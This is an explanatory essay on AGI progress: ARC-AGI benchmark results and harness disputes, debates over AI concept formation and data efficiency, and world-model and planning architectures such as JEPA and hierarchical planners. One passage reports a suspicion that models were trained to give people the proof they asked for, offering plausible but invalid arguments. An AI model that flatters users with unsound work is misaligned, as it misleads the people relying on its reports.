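The best-known attempt to measure intelligence separately from knowledge is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and compares 82 approaches to it.

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows three to five pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, red lines act as mirrors and the solver must draw the reflections of some diamond shapes. The solver gets two attempts, and an almost correct grid gets no credit. The puzzles draw only on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, so remembering facts from the internet should help little.

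ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules with several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Some rules change with the context. The designers chose puzzles that a program can't easily solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. In a study of over 400 people, the average participant solved 60% of the puzzles, and panels of experts solved all of them.

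ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists four skills that the games require: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it. These skills overlap heavily with what Benson-Tilsen and LeCun say is missing.

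Systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. The best competition entry that year reached 55.5%, and within about a year GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at about $12 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 a puzzle. Faisal (2026), in the short news report *ARC Prize 2026*, gives 91.25% for the following year's winner.

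In a survey that runs to February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that all these systems had a fundamental weakness in combining rules. Their figures included an exception, Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The weakness was real but not fundamental, since by July Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

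ARC-AGI-3 scores work differently. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time:

$$\text{score for a level} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

A system that completes the level but takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25%, so low scores reflect slow successes as well as failures.

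When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, but no leading model scored above 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this score scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% three months earlier.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A model needs a program called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves, and controls how much of its earlier work is visible at the next turn. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

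The difference first caused a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the model had done badly because the official harness threw away its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% with the two settings on. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI reported only a tripling, so it may have measured its baseline differently.

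| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
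| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | | Faisal |

The Standard figure is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same treatment. The adapter figure is probably a better guide to what Astra can do, since people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He has good reason to, since in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

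ARC Prize also reported results for different levels of reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it was above 98% at each of these levels. Keeping its reasoning shouldn't have helped so much if Astra had been unable to work out the rules of the games. It seems to have lost most of its points by forgetting what it had already worked out. Memory is one of Benson-Tilsen's examples of X in "we just need X", and here a fairly simple form of it closed nearly the whole gap.

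### What the scores show about intelligence

Astra also took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and written down equations for reflections. This is modest evidence that models can form small concepts as they need them. However, ARC Prize builds the games entirely from core knowledge, so a player has to find a new combination of objects, movement and geometry but never needs a wholly new kind of idea.

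High scores on these puzzles may not show general intelligence. A network with 7 million parameters, far too small to be a useful chatbot, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, so a good part of that test can't require general intelligence. Companies may also have trained their models on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after that test's format became public, and the company hasn't explained the jump in the model's score.

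Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, give some support to this suspicion. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks training on a particular genre would produce this pattern, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did that. The results come from a few games on one private benchmark, so they don't outweigh those from ARC-AGI-3, but they are a reason not to treat ARC-AGI-3 scores as a direct measure of general intelligence.

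According to Vahdati and colleagues, Chollet thinks AGI needs different architectures that learn skills efficiently, not just larger models. The history of ARC is consistent with the view that larger pretraining runs alone would never solve it. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply when systems began to use computation on each puzzle to try out answers and revise them. But later language models also learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and they now do very well on the tests that Chollet designed to expose their weaknesses, so ARC results no longer show that language models are a dead end.

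He can still appeal to efficiency. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra meets that standard within a single game, but it looks much less efficient if we include everything it was trained on before the game started. The winners of the 2025 competition likewise needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

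### New theorems and new concepts

Research mathematics is a harder test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points joined by lines. The conjecture states that if removing any one line never cuts off part of the network, you can choose a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice.

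Mathematicians stated this problem in existing terms, so solving it required a proof but not necessarily a new concept. The same is true of the Erdős conjecture that Alberto says an AI system refuted. A single counterexample is enough to refute a conjecture, and a system can sometimes find one by searching. Either solution could still contain an idea that is useful elsewhere, which mathematicians usually find out by trying to use it.

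Faisal reports a similar point from the ARC Prize organisers, who said that leading AI systems can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Their examples were OpenAI's work on the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The Riemann hypothesis is probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and a second-hand remark in a short news article is not nearly enough evidence that it has been proved.

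Some of the other results are easier to check because a computer can check the steps in many of the AI-written manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention. People still have to check that the formal statement means what its author claims, and read the proofs written in ordinary prose. These checks don't determine whether a proof introduced a new concept.

Nobody seems to have a good test for whether a system has come up with a new sort of idea. Benson-Tilsen points out that he could write a short program that prints many mathematical definitions by slotting known properties into a template. Some would probably be new, and a few might be useful, but he wouldn't be very impressed. He also expects that a model could learn a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave" from examples, which is a new combination but not a new sort of idea. He would be impressed by a model that had been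 the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. He gives no rule for where to draw the line between these cases.

Some of his critics deny that there is a line, because they think concepts are themselves combinations of simpler ones. Curvature, for example, is defined in terms of earlier mathematics. But almost all of the enormous number of possible combinations are worthless, so even if the critics are right, a system still has to pick out the few worth naming. The dispute is then about how well AI systems do this.

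ARC Prize also seems to think its existing tests are inconclusive. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, to measure an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) argues that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already supplied rigorous abstractions. This would explain how a model could prove theorems and still be bad at forming concepts. But these fields also have the automatic graders that reinforcement learning relies on, so either the abstractions or the graders could explain the models' success. ARC-AGI-3 helps to separate the two explanations because its games can be scored automatically but give players no notation or theory. Opus 5 and Astra wrote their own, which favours the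 explanation based on graders, at least for concepts as small as the rules of a puzzle game.

### Learning from little data

Benson-Tilsen thinks that whatever lets people learn quickly also helps them have new ideas, so he takes models' need for so much data as a sign that they lack the algorithms behind both. This worries him more than the prospect of models running out of data. He puts little weight on the need for data as evidence by itself, and says that AGI could arrive even if models still needed a lot of it.

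Nick Tarleton, a commenter, suggested that a less efficient learner might still do everything people do with an affordable amount of brute force. Benson-Tilsen replied that at any given time, brute force only slightly extends what AI systems can do. He expects them to move gradually from short, common tasks with clear feedback to long, unusual ones. He thinks people manage the long ones by practising short ones in a way that builds up to them.

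Demski's main evidence that the need for data isn't built into the transformer is the BabyLM Challenge, which produced GPT-2-level models. He adds that the researchers had small budgets and that larger models generally learn more from the same data, so a bigger project might reach GPT-4's level. He compares current models to a parrot that has read the whole internet, whose problem might just be its brain size.

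The extension from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is only a prediction, though. GPT-2 could write fluent sentences, but GPT-4 could also answer university examination questions. Learning grammar from a small amount of text doesn't show that a model could learn chemistry from a few textbooks.

Success on ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of quick learning, since Astra often worked out a game in fewer moves than most people. But the games are small, and Astra had a huge amount of training before it played them. If Zador is right about innate wiring, a child also starts with some built-in structure, but with nothing comparable to the knowledge Astra gained from training.

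A fair test of data efficiency is hard to define. Benson-Tilsen noticed a loophole in his own prediction about models trained on 300 times less data. Developers could train a small model on the internal activations of a large one and claim to have used very little data. In the extreme case, they could copy the large model's weights and claim to have used none. He says he meant a model trained on at most ten times as many books as a well-read person has finished by age 40, with nothing taken from a larger model.

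### Forming a concept or finding a name for one

Demski's best evidence that models can form concepts is *Connecting the Dots*, the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues in which models worked out the code of an unnamed function. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects that this shows only that a model can attach a label to mental elements it already has, given some examples of how the label applies. He thinks the important step is forming those elements.

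Suppose the function adds five to a number and doubles the result. The model had already learned to add and double. It used examples scattered through its training, without seeing them together in a prompt, to infer which known operations the label stood for. That is real induction, but Benson-Tilsen is right that it doesn't require a new building block.

Demski saw this as another case of defining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. He thinks current models have a little of the relevant ability and will gain more as they grow. Benson-Tilsen also grants that a trained model has a tiny amount of flexible intelligence, but the two disagree about whether it is the beginning of the ability that people have or a by-product of something else. Treutlein and colleagues' experiment fits both views. A more informative version would use data that no short program in the model's existing vocabulary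 could describe, then test whether the model invented a new term and used it on unrelated problems.

### How far a system could go without deep originality

Demski also considers what would happen if Benson-Tilsen were right about creativity. A system might still know everything people have written and be able to reason about it for a very long time. Demski calls everything that follows from combining existing human knowledge the "deductive closure" of that knowledge, a phrase he takes from an attendee at their live debate.

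A larger set also includes what the system could learn by generalising. If $D(K)$ is everything that follows from a body of knowledge $K$ by deduction, and $I(K)$ is $K$ together with everything that one could reasonably infer from it by induction, then Demski's "inductive closure" is the result of repeating

$$K_{n+1} = I(D(K_n))$$

indefinitely, where $K_0$ is what people know now. He thinks that even the deductive closure would put an AI system ahead of every human expert on questions that mostly require expertise, and could already make it dangerous.

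The deductive closure of today's mathematics contains every theorem that follows from today's axioms, even those that people would reach only after inventing new concepts, because a definition is an abbreviation and anyone can rewrite a proof without it at greater length. In principle, then, a mathematician without originality could prove any theorem that an original one could.

In practice, the difficulty of finding a proof by search depends heavily on its length. If there are ten plausible options at each step, a 30-step proof is one of $10^{30}$ candidates, far too many to try. If a good definition shortens the proof to 10 steps, only $10^{10}$ candidates remain. With ten options per step, a thousand times as much computation lets a blind search reach proofs only three steps longer. If training narrows the options to two, the same increase in computation extends the reach by about ten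 steps.

This simple model partly supports both views. Benson-Tilsen can argue that brute force runs out quickly and that new concepts let people go further. Demski can argue that reinforcement learning keeps narrowing the options, and that a system searching for shorter proofs has an incentive to invent definitions. The model also suggests that we can recognise a valuable new concept by whether it shortens many proofs besides the one it was invented for.

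Outside mathematics, the closures have firmer limits because reasoning cannot replace measurements that nobody has made. Inductive conclusions can also be wrong, and each round of the inductive closure treats earlier ones as facts, so errors would build up unless the system could test them against the world.

The models of 2025 were far from even the deductive closure, since Demski kept finding basic mistakes in their proofs. In newer models, the mistakes were only harder to spot. He suspected that the models could recognize a valid step well enough, but that their training had made them too likely to give people the proof they asked for. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this diagnosis, since a proof checker rejects plausible but invalid arguments, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the models got better at mathematics.

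### What would change their minds

In July 2023, Ben Pace, another commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post, tried to turn Benson-Tilsen's position into a prediction. He proposed that within three years, language models wouldn't produce any useful new concept that gained substantial adoption in an existing field, such as use by more than 10% of the people in it or a widely cited paper, and that if one did, AGI would be much nearer. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, though he expected some borderline cases in which a model had helped a person find a concept. The three years ended in July 2026. The proofs and puzzle scores described here aren't concepts of this kind, and most are too recent for a field to have adopted anything from them.

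In 2025, Benson-Tilsen gave a broader rule that what an AI system does can have at most two of three qualities: being interesting (new and useful), being better than what people do, and reflecting an understanding that applies across different subjects. Astra plays the ARC-AGI-3 games better than most people, and its play is fairly general, but the games aren't useful to anyone. A proof of an old conjecture is interesting and goes beyond what people had managed, but he could say that it doesn't show understanding of anything outside its field.

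He also expects that shortly before AGI, models will suddenly need much less data in particular fields. For example, they might produce much more interesting mathematics after seeing little or no mathematics in training. He said he would be confused and somewhat more scared, but not convinced that AGI was imminent, if a model matched GPT-4 after training on less than ten times as much text as a well-read adult has read.

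Demski said that AGI would look further away to him if models kept doing badly on new problems, needing far more data than people, and making poor use of what they know. If nothing extraordinary has happened by 2030, he will count that as evidence against deep learning, and the more strongly he had expected success, the stronger the evidence will be. His nearest test is in 2027, when he expects AI systems to resemble a smart PhD student about as closely as GPT-4 resembled a smart high-school student, including in some of the habits of thought that let a PhD student write a new paper.

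## Architectures with designed parts: world models, planners and workspaces

Some researchers build the missing structure into a system rather than wait to see whether training produces it. They decide in advance which parts a mind needs, such as a memory, a world model or a planner, and how those parts exchange information.

### Cognitive architectures

The oldest designs of this kind are the cognitive architectures. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, has a working memory that describes the current situation and a long-term memory of if–then rules. In each cycle the rules propose steps and the program picks one. If the rules don't settle which step to take, Soar makes that choice a subgoal, works on it in the same way, and saves the result as a new rule. OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel and colleagues launched in 2008, keeps its knowledge in one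 large graph. Separate programs for logical inference, program learning and allocating attention read from and write to the graph. Its successor, Hyperon, stores programs in the graph too, so they can rewrite one another. Stan Franklin's LIDA has a hand-built version of the global workspace.

These designs specify plenty of high-level structure, but specifying where concepts go doesn't explain how to learn them from pictures or text. The rules that Soar saves record conclusions it could already reach, so they make it faster but don't give it new terms to reason in. Programmers therefore mostly had to supply the terms. OpenCog's program learner can build new terms in principle, but the number of combinations to search grows explosively. Its designers hoped that the system's other parts would narrow the search, but nobody has shown this working at close to the scale at which neural networks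 now learn.

### LeCun's six modules

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun also starts from a set of modules, but he requires that gradients can flow through all of them, so that training can supply most of their content. He asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when machines need an enormous number of trials. He answers that the teenager already has a world model and can predict, without trying it, that taking a bend too fast will end in a skid. He says that others had already proposed almost all the ideas in the paper, and that his contribution is to assemble them.

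The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts what will happen next, including what would happen after a proposed series of actions. It should be able to produce several possible futures, since a car at a junction, for example, may or may not stop.

The cost module outputs a single number for how bad a state is. One part, the intrinsic cost, is hardwired. Designers would use it to set basic drives, such as avoiding damage or seeking new situations. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. It trains on past states and their costs, which the short-term memory module stores.

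The actor proposes a series of actions. The world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the gradient of the score shows how to change the actions to improve the score. After some rounds of this, the system carries out the first action and starts again. Engineers have controlled machines this way for decades, usually with world models they wrote by hand.

The configurator sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun hypothesizes that people have only one world-model engine, which the brain reconfigures for each situation. Knowledge from one situation would then be available in others, which might explain reasoning by analogy.

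The configurator therefore controls what the system thinks about, but it is the part LeCun specifies least. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview of the proposal, lists how to build and train the configurator as undecided, along with how to train the critic and use the memory. In his paper, LeCun names three larger challenges for the field. Machines have to learn mostly by observation, reason in ways that gradient-based training can improve, and represent both what they perceive and what they plan at several levels of abstraction and several timescales. He offers possible solutions to all three, but in 2022 his solution to the third, a learned hierarchy of plans, existed mainly as a diagram.

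### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's method for learning by observation is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict the position of every leaf on the trees beside a road, which is impossible and no use to a driver. A JEPA instead predicts a representation of the missing video, a list of numbers computed by a network called an encoder, which can leave out details such as the positions of the leaves.

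At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They take a clip $y$, remove patches from it to get $x$, and minimise

$$\left\| P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\|_1$$

Here $E_\theta$ is the encoder and $P_\phi$ is a second network, the predictor. The predictor takes the representation of the visible patches and a marker $\Delta_y$ that gives the positions of the missing patches, and it predicts the missing patches' representation. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the target.

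The objective has a perfect but useless solution. If the encoder outputs the same numbers $c$ for every video, the predictor can always output $c$, and the loss is $\|c - c\|_1 = 0$. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it can't change the pixels it has to match.

Assran and colleagues use two tricks to prevent collapse. The target comes from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a slow-moving average of $\theta$. The "stop-gradient" operation $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps gradient descent from lowering the loss by making the target easier to predict. The constant solution would still minimize the loss, but in practice training doesn't reach it.

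A more direct approach is to penalise collapse. One such method, VICReg, requires every component of the representation to vary by at least a set amount across examples, and keeps the components as independent of each other as possible. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, use a newer penalty called SIGReg:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. SIGReg is low when the representations $Z$ of many examples form a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction. A constant representation has no spread, so its penalty is high.

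The spread term was not enough when Zhang and colleagues trained on real robot videos from many different rooms. The encoder could satisfy both the prediction and spread terms by recording which room each clip showed. The room never changes during a clip, so it is easy to predict, and it differs between clips, so the representations are well spread. The representations left out the robot, and planning performance fell to zero. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding a third term, which trains the model to infer the action between two consecutive representations.

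A JEPA keeps what it can predict, and LeCun is betting that this is mostly what matters. This failure shows that the bet was wrong on varied scenes, where researchers had to add a hint that the effects of the robot's own actions are important.

### A robot that needed help with its plans

Assran and colleagues turned their video model into a world model for a robot by freezing the encoder and training a new predictor of about 300 million parameters. The predictor takes the current representation and a proposed arm movement, and predicts the next representation. They trained it on less than 62 hours of robot arm video, without rewards or any record of which attempts succeeded.

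The robot receives its goal as a photograph. The planner tries many possible actions in the world model, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the representation of the photograph, samples new actions similar to them, and repeats. The robot then makes the first movement and plans again. The tests used robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials of each task in each.

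With V-JEPA 2, the arm always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up the cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators, moved the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%. A world model that generates video never moved either object successfully, and it took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

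But for picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. The first showed the robot holding the object, and the second the object near its destination. The system followed a fixed schedule, working towards the first photograph for four steps, the second for ten and the final one for four. The researchers had therefore done the high-level planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

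### Learning a hierarchy of plans

A single-level planner fails without the intermediate photographs because it is greedy, choosing actions that immediately make the scene look more like the goal. To move a cup, the arm first has to fetch it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. Looking further ahead would help, but prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are $10^{16}$ possible 16-step plans. If an upper level chooses four intermediate states from ten options each, and a lower level plans four steps to reach each one, there are only $10^4$ upper plans and $4 \times 10^4$ lower ones to consider. This works only if the robot can reach the states that the upper level picks.

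*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a two-level planner of this type on a real robot arm. The lower level uses V-JEPA 2's design. The upper level predicts over longer periods and plans with "macro-actions". Each macro-action is a list of four numbers that a trained network uses to summarise a series of movements. The first state in the upper level's plan becomes the lower level's goal. Given only the final photograph, the two-level planner moved the cup in 70% of 50 trials and the box in 60%. A one-level planner with the same low-level model never succeeded with either.

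The lower model was more accurate for predictions up to a second ahead. Beyond a second and a half, the upper model did better because it made one jump where the lower model made up to 16 small ones. In simulated mazes of medium difficulty, learned macro-actions gave 95% success, compared with 52% when the upper level strung the small actions together. However, both levels used the same representation, so the upper one still had to represent as much detail as the lower one. For the arm, the researchers trained the upper level on stretches of at most four seconds.

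Zhang and colleagues gave each level its own representation. LeCun is one of the senior authors of their paper, which comes partly from AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), the company he started after leaving Meta. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, in the news publication Transformer, AMI Labs aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions in general, which might one day extend beyond the physical world to tasks such as entering a new market.

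In H-JEPA, each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below, and all levels train together. In the hardest simulated test, steering a four-legged "ant" through a maze, a one-level planner succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level planner succeeded 73% of the time and used less computation for planning. Without being trained specifically to favor position, which is more useful for planning, the upper levels kept the ant's position and lost the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead.

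The gain required both separate representations for each level and planning at the upper levels. A three-level planner that used one shared representation did only about half as well in the maze. A three-level model that planned only at the lowest level, and used the upper representations just to measure distance to the goal, succeeded at most 22% of the time.

This is real but limited progress on LeCun's third challenge. The upper levels dropped detail only in environments where some things change at least twice as fast as others, and they dropped little in tasks that involved moving objects. Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. On a block-pushing task, adding a third level made the planner much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level. On real robot video, Zhang and colleagues only checked the plans against recordings of expert movements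 and did not run the plans on a robot.

Designers also still choose the number of levels and the timescale of each, and a person supplies the goal as a picture. In LeCun's terms, the 2025 and 2026 systems have perception, a world model, and a planner that replaces the actor. Their cost function is the distance to the goal picture, and no part of them does the configurator's job of deciding what to work on.

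### Program search joined to neural networks

François Chollet and Gary Marcus think the missing part is symbolic rules or programs that a computer can run exactly. In Chollet's version, the system looks for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen, and a neural network learns to suggest which pieces to try. Designers specify the programming language, the search procedure and the test that a program must pass. The system is supposed to save useful programs as building blocks for later problems.

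The suggestions are essential because the number of candidates multiplies with every step, as in the search for proofs. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried a simple version on ARC-AGI-1. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among them by running them on the puzzle's examples. This solved about half of the public test puzzles, far more than the model solved by answering directly.

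Marcus wants designers to build in more, including explicit variables and basic knowledge of space, time and causes. He often cites AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024. Its programmers wrote an engine that derives every fact it can from a diagram. When the engine gets stuck, a language model trained on computer-generated proofs suggests a point or line to add. On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the engine alone solved 14, and the two together solved 25.

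In both tests, people had already supplied a good notation. Geometry has had one for over two thousand years, and ARC puzzles consist of small coloured grids. Saved programs could in principle become new concepts, which Benson-Tilsen thinks current systems can't produce. But Greenblatt's system saved nothing from one puzzle to the next, and AlphaGeometry can't add a new kind of object to geometry, so neither test is much evidence of whether this would work.

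### A coordination layer above a language model

In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chang (2026) agrees with LeCun that language models only do fast, automatic pattern completion. But he thinks we should keep them and add a layer of deliberate control on top.

He specifies four levels of control. The first chooses examples and instructions that get the model to use the right pattern. The second checks whether the model's written reasoning supports its answer. The third records commitments and reasons so the system can return to an earlier state. The fourth runs a debate between several copies of the model and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. A hand-written formula makes each copy defend its position less strongly in response to a well-supported argument. The language model doesn't change,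 so all the learning happens before the layer is added.

Chang summarises the first level in a score for how strongly a prompt supports a rule:

$$S = \rho_d - d_r - \gamma \log k$$

$\rho_d$ measures how consistently the prompt points to the rule, $d_r$ measures how easily small changes in wording upset the answer, and $k$ is the number of examples, each of which adds to the penalty. The model follows whichever rule has the higher score, so its behaviour should switch suddenly. For instance, after seeing "7 − 4 = 11" and "5 − 2 = 7", every leading model he tested answered 11 to "8 − 3". He calls the theory descriptive rather than predictive.

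His main test used 100 mathematics problems with false hints. GPT-5.1 followed the false hint 11.4% of the time. Adding a separate judge that compared the reasoning with the answer and sent contradictions back for another try reduced the rate to zero, while the system accepted 88% of correct hints.

This is a useful result for an intervention that takes little effort, but it is weak evidence for a theory of general intelligence. Zero failures in 100 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Chang also reports that the written reasoning had already reached the right answer in 11.4% of the failures. If that figure is right, the model had reasoned wrongly in most of the failures, and lack of control over a known answer explains only a few.

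On a set of questions about cause and effect, leading models scored at least 96% on Chang's safety measure when asked about observed patterns. When asked what would have happened had things been different, GPT-4 Turbo scored 75% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. Chang predicts that no model will narrow this gap to within ten points through scaling or reinforcement learning alone. Much stronger models had appeared by the end of 2026, so his prediction should be easy to check.

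### Whether general models absorb the designed parts

The bitter lesson suggests that designed parts help for a while and then become unnecessary. Mathematics provides a recent example. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a successor to AlphaGeometry and a system that wrote formal proofs. A year later, its Gemini model reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, with no symbolic engine. The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude also formed without anyone building it as a module.

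Something similar may be starting in robotics. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner has one level and receives only the final photograph. A curve fitted to the prediction errors of the models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately forecast the errors of the two larger ones. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until training had used about $10^{22}$ FLOP. On a real arm, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%.

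| System | Levels of planning | Photographs supplied | Pick-and-place success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assran and colleagues | One | Final and two intermediate | 80% cup, 65% box |
| One-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | One | Final | 0% cup, 0% box |
| Two-level planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Two | Final | 70% cup, 60% box |
| Zholus and colleagues, largest model | One | Final | 27% |

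The table supports only a rough comparison because the laboratories, cameras and objects differed. Scaling up a one-level planner seems to have let it do some of what people previously had to do for it, but a much smaller system with a second level did more.

Robots that use no world model are a stronger challenge to LeCun. The model $\pi_{0.5}$ maps camera images and a written instruction directly to actions. In the two-level experiment, it moved the cup in 68% of trials, almost as often as the hierarchical planner, but it succeeded with the box in only 36% and had trained on far more data. In RoboJEPA's tests, it succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but never at simply lifting an object, perhaps because its training data rarely included that instruction.

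Defenders of designed parts can reply that RoboJEPA is itself a designed system. Its makers specified the world model and the planner, and scaled up only the world model. On a task that required reaching around an obstacle, bigger models did not reliably beat smaller ones until the researchers trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Extra size also can't replace missing data, and the fitted curves suggest that the models trained on two-step predictions were already near the lowest error possible with that method and data. Robot recordings are much scarcer than text, so a part that language models can learn for themselves may still be worth building into a robot.

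That reply implies that the benefit of a second level will persist as world models grow, while the bitter lesson implies that it will shrink. Adding a second level to RoboJEPA models of every size would test this directly. The only comparison of this kind so far is a small one from the two-level planner's own evaluation, on a simulated block-pushing task. A one-level model enlarged to match the planner's size didn't catch up and sometimes did worse.

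## Recurrent computation and learning during use

Planners and world models add parts to a system, but some researchers think the transformer itself has more basic limitations. A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a difficult step before producing an output. Its weights also normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that loop internally while working on a problem, or that keep learning while people use them.

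### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can compute only functions in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. These are the functions that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute, even if it gets wider for longer inputs. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate steps first.

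Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a long list of instructions says which two positions to swap.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| Swap positions 3 and 4 | E C D A B |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 before positions 1 and 2 gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E. But you only need to remember the current row, which is one of $5! = 120$ arrangements. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time, can therefore solve the problem.

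A single pass through a transformer can't solve it for lists of every length, unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ turns out to equal a larger class called $\mathsf{NC}^1$. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved it. (Four cups would be easier, because their rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure.)

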